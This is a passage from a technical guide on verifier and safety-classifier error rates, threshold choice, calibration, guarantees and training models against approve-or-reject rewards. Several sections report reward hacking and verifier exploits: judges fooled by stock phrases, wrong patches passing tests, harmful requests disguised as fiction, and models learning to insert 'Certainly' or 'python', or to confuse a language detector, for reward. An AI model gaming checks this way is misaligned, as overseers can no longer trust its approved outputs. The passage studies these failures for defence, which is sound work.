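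The error rates can also shift in a predictable direction. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare. In approval terms, both the FAR and the TAR rise. A safety classifier developed on blatant attacks could behave the same way on everyday traffic, where harmful requests may be milder and harmless ones more obviously harmless.

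#### Filtering alone does less harm than it seems

A change in error rates doesn't always make the decision wrong. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) studied cervical smear tests in 1,781 women. Age affected the test's sensitivity or specificity but not its likelihood ratios, so a given result changed the odds of disease by the same factor at any age. The paper reserves "bias" for cases in which the likelihood ratios also change, which changes the probability of disease after the test.

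A similar distinction applies to outputs that a verifier has already filtered. Suppose a developer filters outputs at the lenient point, then applies the same verifier's strict point to those that pass. Among these, the strict point approves 44% of the good outputs (40 of 90) and 10% of the bad ones (0.5 of 5). Its FAR is now 20 times the original 0.5%, and the ratio of TAR to FAR has fallen from 80 to 4.4. But if 10% of the original outputs were good, the lenient filter has also raised that share to 67%. The two changes cancel out, so precision is 90%, the same as with the strict point alone.

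Combining the new base rate with the old error rates counts the same evidence twice. With a base rate of 67% and a FAR of 0.5%, this would suggest a precision of 99.4%, which is too high. Likewise, in best-of-N on a single prompt, a winning candidate with a score of 0.9 is exactly as likely to be good as any other candidate with that score. The remedy is to treat the score as a probability, based on unfiltered outputs, and apply the cost rule to it once.

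This works only while selection acts on the score and the generator stays the same. If the generator's outputs change, the same score can mean something different.

### How an optimizer changes the bad outputs

A small group of bad outputs can account for most false approvals once an optimizer finds it. Suppose 0.1% of bad outputs are exploits, and the verifier approves 90% of exploits and 0.1% of other bad outputs. The measured FAR is 0.001 × 90% + 0.999 × 0.1%, or 0.19%. If an optimizer raises the share of exploits to half of all bad outputs, the FAR becomes 45%, with no change to the verifier or its threshold.

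As in the earlier example, readers can hardly detect exploits from the original AUC. Exploits make up one bad output in 1,000, so they would lower the AUC by at most 0.001 even if they outscored every good output.

Suppose also that the verifier approves 40% of good outputs and the base rate stays at 10%:

| Exploits as a share of bad outputs | FAR | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 96% |
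| 1% | 1.0% | 82% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 33% |
| 50% | 45% | 9% |

In the last row, the verifier approves a larger share of bad outputs than of good ones, so the approved outputs are slightly worse than a random sample. Using the threshold becomes worse than approving nothing long before that. At a cost ratio of 10, this happens once exploits exceed about 0.4% of bad outputs, only four times their original share.

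Even without an optimizer, a single round of filtering concentrates exploits. They are 0.1% of the bad outputs the verifier scores but 47% of those it approves. A model or attacker that learns from approved outputs is therefore exposed to a very different set of bad outputs from the one in the test set.

Approval rates as high as 90% are realistic for some verifiers. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites tests in which researchers gave language-model judges a single symbol or a stock opening phrase instead of an answer. The average FAR was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Both are old models, but the survey found that larger judges were not reliably safer. Attackers also find more exploits when they can make more attempts. In a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker produced a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests for 18.4% of tasks with one attempt,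 and for 28.5% when it could keep trying.

A more useful report gives a separate approval rate for each kind of bad output. The overall FAR is a weighted average of these rates, so a change in the mix can't push it above the highest one. Here that limit is 90%, which is a much better guide to the risk under optimization than the measured 0.19%. The limit covers only the kinds that someone has thought to test, and it assumes that each kind's rate stays the same. When one kind has a very high rate, fixing the verifier usually makes more sense than raising the threshold, since exploits may score higher than most good outputs.

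### Error rates that change with the generator

Error rates can also shift when nobody is trying to exploit the verifier. In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues found that the more accurate a model was on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, the more often its wrong programs passed the unit tests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* repeated the analysis with 17 models on HumanEval. The FAR ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and the ranking of models by FAR almost matched their ranking by accuracy (a correlation of 0.97). On MBPP, the correlation was 0.95 across ten models.

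A stronger model can have a higher FAR and still have fewer wrong programs among those approved. Suppose that the tests approve every correct program, and that a weak generator is right 10% of the time with a FAR of 1.5%, while a strong one is right 90% of the time with a FAR of 31%. About 12% of the weak generator's approved programs are wrong, and about 3% of the strong generator's. But a developer who used the old FAR of 1.5% for the strong generator would expect only 0.2% of its approved programs to be wrong.

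For verifiers that give a score, the same paper traces the effect to the threshold. It used 19 reward models to score answers to the MATH-500 problems from Llama-3.1-70B and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 approved the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When a separate threshold was set for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about what chance would produce. The larger model's answers, right and wrong, had received higher scores. In signal detection terms, the fixed threshold was therefore a more lenient criterion for the larger model, while discrimination was on the whole no worse.

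This is encouraging, because a developer can fix it by choosing a new threshold for each generator. Pass-or-fail unit tests have no threshold to adjust, so the remedy there is to write more tests. However, the evidence covers only one pair of models from the same family and one set of problems, and it compares the generators only where 90% of correct answers pass. It provides little evidence about the part of the curve a developer would use with a strict threshold, where perhaps 40% pass.

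Zhou and colleagues found a larger change. They had 15 models each act as both generator and verifier on 2,347 math problems and on questions of knowledge and logic. When Qwen2.5-72B verified math answers, it rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its FAR was 32% for the first generator and 83% for the second. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems on which every generator gave at least one wrong answer.

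Approval by this verifier is very weak evidence that an answer from Qwen3-32B is correct. Even if the verifier approved every correct answer, its approval would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by only 1/0.83, or 1.2. For Llama-3.1-8B, the multiplier could be as high as 3.1.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that stronger generators make errors that are harder to spot, so more changes than the scores. Weak generators contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes, while a strong generator may miss a case early and then reason consistently to a wrong answer. A separate language model that looked for surface errors found fewer of them as generators improved. But these verifiers gave only a verdict, so we can't tell from the results how much of the change a new threshold could have removed.

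Verification therefore helps weaker generators more. On 181 fairly easy math problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. With strong generators, replacing a small verifier with GPT-4o made little difference, because neither verifier could detect many of the generators' errors.

These studies compare different generators at a single point in time and don't follow one model through training. Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has directly measured how much tests on a fixed set of outputs understate exploitable errors during reinforcement learning. They recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and testing language-model verifiers with deliberate attacks.

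### Setting a threshold when candidates respond to it

A developer who expects candidates to adapt can allow for that in advance. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification and treat it as a game in which the developer announces a threshold and candidates then decide whether to raise their scores.

In the simplest version, each candidate gains one unit from approval and loses one unit for each standard deviation by which it raises its score. Any candidate less than one standard deviation below the threshold will therefore raise its score just enough to pass. It does this without improving the output, for example by padding an answer with confident phrases or disguising a harmful request as fiction.

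Take the checker with a d′ of 2 again, with a base rate of 50% and a cost ratio of 10:

| Who raises their scores | Threshold | FAR | TAR | Cost per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.15 | 1.6% | 44% | 359 |
| Bad candidates only, old threshold | 2.15 | 12.5% | 44% | 904 |
| Bad candidates only, best threshold | 3.80 | 0.25% | 3.6% | 495 |
| Everyone, best threshold | 3.15 | 1.6% | 44% | 359, plus the cost of the boosts |

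If everyone games the score, the developer can raise the threshold by one standard deviation and approve exactly the same candidates as before. But 72% of the good candidates who pass will then have to boost their scores, which they didn't need to do before. A biologist, for example, might have to spend time rewording a harmless question so that it looks less alarming.

Honest candidates fare much worse if only bad ones game the score. The best threshold then rises by 1.65, more than the boost itself, because gaming also makes the two groups harder to tell apart. For a boost of g standard deviations, the best threshold for this checker is:

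threshold = 1 + g/2 + ln(β)/(2 − g)

At the new threshold, fewer than 4% of good candidates pass, and the developer saves only 1% compared with approving nothing. If the boost reached 2, good and bad candidates would have the same chance of passing at any threshold, so the score would not help tell them apart.

The game assumes that everyone submitting a bad candidate knows the threshold and can inflate the candidate's score by the same amount. It also assumes that a higher score never reflects a better output. But a higher threshold can lead to better outputs, as when a programmer fixes a bug to pass a stricter set of tests. A developer should therefore prefer checks that are easier to pass by improving the output than by disguising its faults.

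Making the score harder to game also helps good candidates. Reducing the boost from 1 to 0.5 would lower the best threshold from 3.80 to 2.79, raise the TAR from 3.6% to 22%, and reduce the cost from 495 to 448.

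## Calibrating scores and measuring rare false approvals

The running example uses exact error rates, but in practice a developer has to estimate them from labeled examples. Estimates of the false approval rate are least certain at strict thresholds, because few bad outputs pass.

### Putting scores on one scale

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding any function of the prompt to a reward model's scores leaves every preference probability unchanged. Two reward models trained on pairwise comparisons can therefore fit the data equally well even if one scores every answer to a tax question 3 points higher.

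These offsets make a single cutoff stricter on some prompts than on others. Suppose a checker has a d′ of 2 on every prompt, and the offsets are normally distributed with the same standard deviation as the scores within a prompt. To keep the overall FAR at 1%, the developer has to raise the cutoff from 2.33 to 3.29, which lowers the TAR from 37% to 18%. Even then, the FAR is about 10% on a prompt whose scores run two standard deviations high, while almost nothing passes, good or bad, on a prompt whose scores run equally low.

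Some offsets carry information about difficulty. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, the language model that rated patches for SWE-bench Verified had an AUC of 0.79 when patches for all issues were pooled, but 0.75 when each patch was compared only with others for the same issue. An issue's average score correlated at 0.59 with the share of attempts that solved it. Part of the pooled AUC therefore came from recognizing easy issues, which helps in deciding whether to submit anything but not in choosing between two patches for one issue.

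A developer can do a simple check for offsets by comparing average scores across groups of prompts. *Poolwise* (2026) does this for seventeen released reward models, for example by comparing longer prompts with shorter ones. A gap may reflect a real difference in quality, so the developer also needs labels from each group.

Developers usually correct for this by subtracting a per-prompt baseline from each score, such as the average score of several answers to the same prompt. This can move the cutoff in the wrong direction, because the average is higher when more of the answers are good. For the checker with a d′ of 2, the average is 1.8 on an easy prompt with a 90% base rate and 0.2 on a hard one with a 10% base rate. Subtracting the average makes the cutoff 1.6 standard deviations higher on the easy prompt than on the hard one, but under the cost rule, at a cost ratio of 10, it should be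 2.2 lower. Using the average score of a few known bad answers as the baseline avoids this problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* instead converts scores to log-odds and estimates an offset for each task.

### Turning scores into probabilities

Even without offsets, a reward score is not a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step before anyone uses such scores for safety decisions. There are three common methods, each of which needs labeled examples that played no part in training the checker:

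- **Platt scaling** fits a straight line, log-odds = a × score + b.
- **Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by a single number, T, which is above 1 for an overconfident checker.
- **Isotonic regression** sorts the examples by score and merges neighboring groups until the share of good items never falls as the score rises. Each group's share becomes its probability.

These methods change which point on the ROC curve the cost rule selects, but none of them makes the checker better at separating good outputs from bad ones.

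Platt scaling needs relatively few examples, but it fits a straight line to the log-odds, which is the wrong shape when good and bad scores have different spreads, as in the running example. Isotonic regression assumes no particular shape but is unreliable at the top of the range. If the highest-scoring group has 20 examples and all are good, isotonic regression gives outputs in that group a 100% probability of being good, which would justify approval at any cost ratio. But with only 20 examples, the true share of bad outputs in that group could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

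Overconfidence has the same effect as a lower cost ratio. If a yes-or-no checker needs a temperature of T, a threshold meant for a cost ratio of R actually applies a ratio of R^(1/T):

| Temperature needed | Effective ratio when the developer intends 10 | Effective ratio when the developer intends 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.77 (overconfident) | 3.7 | 13.5 |
| 1 (calibrated) | 10 | 100 |
| 0.40 (underconfident) | 316 | 100,000 |

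The temperatures in the table are the highest and lowest that *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) reports for versions of Laya, an open model that returns a probability for each of several options. The paper also measures the cost of using such scores when a person reviews every rejected answer, taking the cost of one human review as the unit. When a wrong approval cost 10, temperature scaling reduced the cost of an overconfident version from 0.99 to 0.79 per item. When a wrong approval cost 100, it reduced the cost from 3.04 to 1.28. Sending every item to a person would have cost 1.00 per item, so in the second case even the calibrated scores were worse than using no checker.

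Picking the cutoff with the lowest measured cost, without calibrating the scores, is risky at high cost ratios because the choice depends on a few errors. For another version of Laya, at a cost ratio of 100, the cost on new data was 0.90 per item with this method, compared with 0.59 for the cutoff from the formula.

Good average calibration can also hide bad calibration on one kind of request. After temperature scaling, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for one version of Laya was 4.5 percentage points overall but 31 points on requests about dates and times. (Part of that difference comes from the small number of such requests.)

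Rounding also limits how strict a threshold can be. Jev, a commercial model of the same kind, rounds its probabilities to two decimals. In Brom and Weigang's Portuguese test, it gave 728 answers a probability of 1.00, and 724 of them were right. Those odds of 181 to 1 are too low to justify approval at a cost ratio of 1,000, even though 1.00 is the top score. Recalibration can't separate the 728 answers from one another because they all have the same score.

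### How many bad examples a claim needs

Suppose a checker rejects all n bad examples in a test. If its true FAR is f, the chance of this is (1 − f)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for f gives an upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Showing that the FAR is at most 1% takes 299 bad examples with no false approvals. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995, and a limit of 0.01% takes 29,956. Only bad examples count toward these totals, so if one request in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample would need about 3 million requests to contain 2,995 harmful ones.

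A checker needs to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. With a true FAR of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, it has only a 22% chance of rejecting all 2,995 examples. To pass nine times in ten, it would need a true FAR of about 0.0035%. A larger test can allow some errors. With one false approval, the upper limit on the FAR is about 4.7/n, so about 4,740 examples would be enough to keep it within 0.1%.

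The formula assumes independent examples, but answers to the same prompt are not independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which checker failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight answers to the same prompt. At that correlation, eight answers provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. A test of 2,995 bad answers, eight per prompt, would support a limit of roughly 0.5% instead of 0.1%. Using more prompts with fewer answers each makes the test more informative.

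Best-of-N selection needs larger tests as N grows, because high-scoring wrong answers can be too rare to appear in a small test but still win often among many candidates. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) proves that certifying accuracy to within ε for up to K candidates takes on the order of K/ε generated answers, whatever the score distribution. For 1,000 candidates and a margin of one percentage point, that is about 100,000 answers.

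### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

These sample sizes apply to a threshold chosen in advance. Choosing the most lenient threshold that meets the target on a test set favors thresholds that met it by luck, which is why about half the thresholds in Tong and colleagues' simulation exceeded the cap. Three methods deal with this problem.

**The Neyman-Pearson order-statistic rule** caps the FAR. Tong and colleagues describe it as follows:

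1. Set aside n bad examples that played no part in training the checker.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank k, calculate the chance that a threshold at the k-th score has a true FAR above the cap α. This is the chance that at least k of the n examples fall in the lowest 1 − α of all bad scores, which follows from the binomial distribution.
4. Choose the lowest rank for which this chance is at most 5%, and approve only outputs that score above it.

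For a 5% cap, the rule needs at least 59 bad examples, since 0.95^59 is just below 5%. With exactly 59, the threshold is the highest of their scores, and the true FAR averages 1.7%, far below the cap. More examples allow a more lenient threshold. For the checker with a d′ of 2, the TAR averages roughly 39% with 59 bad examples and 57% with 500, compared with 64% if the developer knew the score distribution exactly.

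**Learn then Test**, which takes its name from *Learn then Test* (2021), can limit many kinds of error. In the version that Messoudi and Mansar use, it limits the share of approved items that are bad:

1. Before looking at the calibration data, list candidate thresholds from strictest to most lenient.
2. At the strictest one, count the approved items and the bad ones among them.
3. Calculate the chance of seeing so few bad items if their true share were exactly at the limit.
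4. If that chance is at most 5%, certify the threshold and test the next one. Otherwise stop.
5. Use the most lenient certified threshold. If there is none, approve nothing.

With a 5% limit, a threshold that approves 200 items passes only if at most 4 of them are bad. A threshold that approves fewer than 59 items can't pass even if all of them are good, so the list should start with a threshold that approves enough items. Testing many thresholds needs no further correction, because the guarantee fails only if the first threshold that truly exceeds the limit passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

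**Conformal risk control** limits the average of a loss that never increases as the threshold rises. For the FAR, the algorithm scores n bad examples and picks the most lenient threshold at which (number approved + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than the cap. A 5% cap requires only 19 examples, and with 500 the algorithm can approve 24, compared with 16 under the Neyman-Pearson rule. The guarantee is weaker because the FAR stays within the cap only on average over possible calibration sets. With 500 examples, it exceeds the cap for nearly half of them. The method suits a developer who sets many thresholds and cares about their average FAR, but not one who sets a single threshold for a dangerous topic.

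*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that guarantees of this kind hold no matter how poor the underlying model is. If the model is poor, the threshold is set so that little or nothing passes.

#### What the guarantees cost

Messoudi and Mansar compared three rules on six datasets covering content moderation, prompt injection, unsafe agent behavior and document filtering. They tested 47 combinations of model and dataset at six limits from 5% to 50%, for a total of 282 cases. The naive rule treated each score as a true probability, the empirical rule used the measured share of bad items, and Learn then Test allowed a 10% chance of failure.

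| | Naive | Empirical | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a measurable result | 250 | 209 | 153 |
| Share of those over the limit | 42.0% | 51.7% | 7.8% |
| Average excess (percentage points) | 7.09 | 1.17 | 0.10 |

Learn then Test looks better partly because it found no acceptable threshold in 129 cases, many of them presumably difficult. But even as a share of all 282 cases, it exceeded the limit in 4%, compared with 37% for the naive rule and 38% for the empirical one. At the 5% limit, it certified a threshold in 10 of 47 cases, and none of those thresholds exceeded it. Learn then Test can also be less strict than the naive rule. On one moderation dataset with a 15% limit, the naive threshold for Jev let through 69% of harmless prompts, while the Learn then Test threshold let through 97% and stayed within the limit.

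Brom and Weigang reached a similar result by treating 2,000 labeled items as the whole population and repeatedly drawing calibration sets from them. In 147 of 190 tests, thresholds based on measured accuracy alone missed their target clearly more than 5% of the time. Learn then Test did so in none of them. In one test with a 99% accuracy target, thresholds based on measured accuracy alone approved 848 of every 1,000 answers and missed the target in 39% of draws, while Learn then Test approved 338 and missed it in 1.4%.

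A limit on the share of approved items that are bad holds only when the mix of items matches the calibration set. In the moderation example, 44% of all prompts and 12.8% of approved prompts were harmful, which implies a FAR of about 18%. If only 1% of prompts were harmful, the same threshold would make only 0.2% of approved prompts harmful, so a much more lenient threshold would meet the 15% limit. A cap on the FAR doesn't depend on the base rate in this way.

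### When the outputs change

All three methods assume that future items come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Brom and Weigang set thresholds for Jev in English with a 95% accuracy target, and the thresholds met that target in only 8 of 51 other language and regional settings. Ordinary typing errors also broke a guarantee based on clean text. When Brom and Weigang collected new items for six of their tests, even Learn then Test missed the target in two.

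Optimization is a harder case because it makes exploits more common. If exploits are the only bad outputs that pass, and they make up one in 10,000 bad outputs, the checker has a 74% chance of rejecting all 2,995 bad examples. That result would correctly put the upper limit on its FAR at 0.1%. If training then raises exploits to 10% of bad outputs, the FAR rises to 10%, a hundred times that limit.

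The remedy is to label outputs from the system that the checker will actually face, after any search or training. Because false approvals are rare, a developer should label a larger share of the high-scoring outputs and then weight the results to correct for it. Suppose the current model produces 100,000 outputs, the checker approves 2,000 of them, and there is time to label 2,000:

| | Total | Labeled | Bad among labeled | Weight | Estimated bad |
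|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 2,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Rejected | 98,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 98 | 93,100 |

The estimated FAR is 60 / 93,160, or 0.064%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.04% to 0.09%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 3.1%. A simple random sample of 2,000 outputs would contain only about one false approval, with a 30% chance of containing none. Labeling extra outputs from the very top of the score range is also worthwhile because exploits tend to collect there.

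Weights can also adapt old labels to a new mix of known kinds of output. They can't account for kinds missing from the old sample, so fresh outputs are necessary.

The developer has to repeat the measurement as the model changes, which can happen quickly. In a training run cited by Gupta and Joshi that used the model's own majority answer as the reference, the reward's accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising. Each repeated check also increases the chance that at least one guarantee fails. With twenty independent checks at 95% confidence, that chance is 64%. Keeping it to 5% requires 99.75% confidence in each check, which raises the number of bad examples needed for a 0.1% limit from 2,995 to 5,989.

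#### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies that train models with automatic checkers. Its main items are:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Checker | Identity, version and settings, with the grader used for final evaluation listed separately |
| Checker errors | FAR and false rejection rate, or Youden's J with an interval, on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or systematic; results of deliberate attacks |
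| Training | A trusted measure of quality beside the training reward; the best and final versions of the model; variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison with random rewards; test questions newer than the model; results by category |
| Rewards without reference answers | How often the reward itself is right, not only the model-generated label |
| Data | Audited reference labels; published verdicts and code |

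Choosing a threshold requires both error rates, because checkers with different error rates can have the same J. The strict point has a J of 39.5%, and so does a checker that approves 60% of good outputs and 20.5% of bad ones. A developer should report both error rates, the threshold, the cost ratio used to choose it and the number of independent bad examples.

### Errors in the reference labels

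A very low FAR is hard to measure even with a large sample, because some items labeled "bad" are good. If a share e of them are good, and the checker approves those as often as other good items, then:

measured FAR = (1 − e) × true FAR + e × TAR

Suppose a checker approves 0.1% of bad examples (its true FAR) and 40% of good ones (its TAR), and 1% of the examples labeled "bad" are good. Its measured FAR is then about 0.5%, four-fifths of which comes from label errors. Among 2,995 examples labeled "bad", about 30 are good and the checker approves about 12 of those, so it has almost no chance of passing a test that allows no false approvals. To keep label error below a tenth of a 0.1% limit at this TAR, no more than one "bad" label in 4,000 can be wrong.

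Real labels are much less accurate than that. According to Gupta and Joshi, 16.4% of the answers labeled wrong in one study were correct, as were 38.5% of the 226,000 answers in an audit of a rule-based checker's rejections. On the MBPP programming tasks, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of these apparent false approvals were wrong.

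These mistakes make a checker look worse than it is. Mistakes that make it look better are more dangerous. If a reviewer misses the same flaw as the checker, the output counts as a correct approval and is left out of the FAR. Suppose a checker approves 10 of 10,000 bad outputs, and the reviewer's only errors are missing 5 of those 10. The measured FAR is then about 0.05%, half the true figure. Adding more language-model judges may not help much, because their errors overlap. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

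Statistical methods can correct for labels that are wrong at random. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that such errors make the ordinary Neyman-Pearson rule too strict, and adapts the rule to use a lower threshold. When the FAR is tiny, these corrections are very sensitive to the assumed rate of label errors. In the example with a measured FAR of 0.5%, if the developer knows only that between 0.8% and 1.2% of the labels are wrong, the corrected FAR could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.18%.

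Checking the decisive labels by hand works better, and a careful reviewer can re-examine all 15 or so apparent false approvals among the 2,995 examples in an afternoon. The reviewer should also re-examine a random sample of approved outputs labeled "good", because any missed false approvals are among those outputs. Correcting only the apparent false approvals can lower the measured FAR but never raise it.

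## Training a model against an approve-or-reject reward

Training a model on a verifier's verdicts changes the outputs the verifier scores next. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an approved answer gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0. The harm from an error therefore depends on whether the model can learn to repeat it.

### The ideal case

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then tries to maximize:

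average reward − β × KL divergence

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the verifier always gives the same output the same verdict, the best possible model comes from multiplying the original probability of every approved output by e^(1/β), leaving the probabilities of rejected outputs unchanged, and then rescaling them all to sum to 1.

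Dorner and colleagues prove that as β shrinks towards zero, rejected outputs disappear and approved ones keep their original proportions. The trained model then behaves exactly like the original model drawing answers until one passes, so it has the same ceiling. In the running example, at a base rate of 10%, that ceiling is 67% at the lenient point and 90% at the strict one. They offer this proof as an explanation for why Xiong and colleagues had found that fine-tuning a model on its own approved answers can compete with reinforcement learning on the same reward.

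The lenient point gives the more accurate model when the penalty is strong. This holds for β above about 0.29, where training multiplies the odds of an approved output by less than 30. The lenient point also did better in sampling with 28 candidates or fewer.

Real training differs from this ideal. Some developers leave out the penalty, and the objective then gives the maximum reward to any model whose outputs all pass, including one that answers every prompt with the same exploit. Which of these models emerges depends on the course of training. The proof also covers only one prompt at a time, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an exploit it learns on one prompt can spread to others. In the earlier example, where exploits were 0.1% of bad outputs, the ideal model would use an exploit in about 2% of its answers, but a real model could end up using one in every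 answer.

### Random errors and the speed of learning

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in the verdicts. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the output is good or bad. A systematic error depends on some other property of the prompt or output, such as a format or keyword, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid it.

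When errors are random, no bad output is certain to pass. Over many attempts, the average reward is the TAR for each good output and the FAR for each bad one. The ideal model multiplies the original odds of a good answer by e^(J/β), where J is Youden's J, or TAR − FAR. If J is positive, this factor grows without limit as β shrinks, so the ideal model's share of good answers can get arbitrarily close to 100%.

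How quickly training gets there depends on the algorithm. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common choice, generates a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive its speed when errors are random. Let p be the share of the model's current answers to a prompt that are good.

1. The verifier approves a share q = p × TAR + (1 − p) × FAR of the answers.
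2. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, σ = √(q(1 − q)). The result is the answer's advantage. On average, it is J/σ higher for good answers than for bad ones.
3. An update raises the log-odds of a good answer in proportion to p(1 − p) × J/σ. The factor p(1 − p) reflects the need for both kinds of answer, since the algorithm learns from the contrast.
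4. A small rise in the log-odds raises p by p(1 − p) times as much.

Putting these together, with η as the learning rate:

change in p per step = η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

Every factor except J is positive, so accuracy rises if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero and falls if J is negative. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how fast the model learns but not the eventual outcome.

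In the running example, J is 0.85 at the lenient point and 0.395 at the strict one. How much faster the model learns at the lenient point also depends on σ. With large groups, it learns 1.3 times as fast there as at the strict point when 10% of answers are good, 1.7 times as fast at 50% and 2.7 times as fast at 90%. The model learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. With eight answers per prompt and 10% good answers, this happens in 69% of groups at the strict point and 31% at the lenient one, so the model learns about 1.9 times as fast at the lenient point, rather than 1.3.

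#### Tests with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with groups of eight and no KL penalty. They randomly flipped the verdicts of a set of unit tests and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate problems.

| J | FAR | False rejection rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
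| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicts. The claim about the final outcome is less well supported, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped.

At a J of 0.3, false approvals did more damage than false rejections. The speed formula explains this result better than the late-stage convergence rates Rad and colleagues connect it to. Those rates imply the opposite, since errors should shrink faster when the verifier never rejects a good answer. For a given J, false approvals make σ larger than false rejections do when fewer than half of the answers are good, and smaller when more than half are. At 12.8% accuracy with groups of eight, the model should learn about a quarter faster from a verifier that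 makes only false rejections than from one that makes only false approvals.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports the opposite asymmetry. When two small Qwen2.5 models were trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, false rejections lowered accuracy faster than false approvals did. A possible reason, given the formula, is that a model can get more than half of such easy problems right. The same experiments count against the claim about fate, because generating more answers per prompt brought sharply diminishing returns and did not close the gap with clean rewards.

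A KL penalty can make the loss permanent. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles at a mixture of good and bad answers that depends on J, so more steps can't recover the loss. Gupta and Joshi report losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random errors in one set of experiments from *Noise-corrected GRPO*, run with a KL penalty and a fixed training budget. Part of that loss came from leaving out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update. The paper's method estimates how often a verifier flips the reward and corrects the learning signal accordingly, which raised math scores by up to 6.7 points.

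How errors are distributed within a group also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and inverted every reward in some groups. Inverting 20% of groups lowered performance by less than 1 point, and inverting 30% lowered it by about 2. An inverted group pushes the model in the wrong direction, but the intact groups outweigh it. Corrupting only 10% of verdicts, independently for each answer or each unit test, lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points across two models, because this scrambles the ranking within many more groups.

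### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic grading errors by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on chains of decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An exact checker graded every answer, and they then changed some verdicts according to a fixed rule. Training ran for 500 steps, each with 64 new questions and four answers per question. The researchers tested the trained models on 500 fresh questions.

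| Errors in the training reward | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Approves 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common math format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Approves answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
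| Approves anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Approves anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Before training, Qwen was right 20.6% of the time and OLMo 16.2%. In a delay, accuracy lags behind the ideal run but approaches a similar level. OLMo, however, had not caught up by step 500 when the checker rejected half of its right answers. In a plateau, accuracy rises but levels off well below the ideal run. In a collapse, the model loses the ability it had before training.

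Systematic false rejections only delayed learning because the models found ways to avoid them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic. But if a checker rejects every answer in some subject, a model can't avoid the rejections and learns nothing in that subject.

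False approvals stop learning in a different way. When the checker accepted near misses, the FAR rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, which left GRPO with almost no reward differences to learn from. The two keywords had such different effects because each came with its own style of answer. Models trained on "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly reasoned correctly, while those trained on "python" wrote something resembling a program and made up its output.

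#### Predicting plateau or collapse

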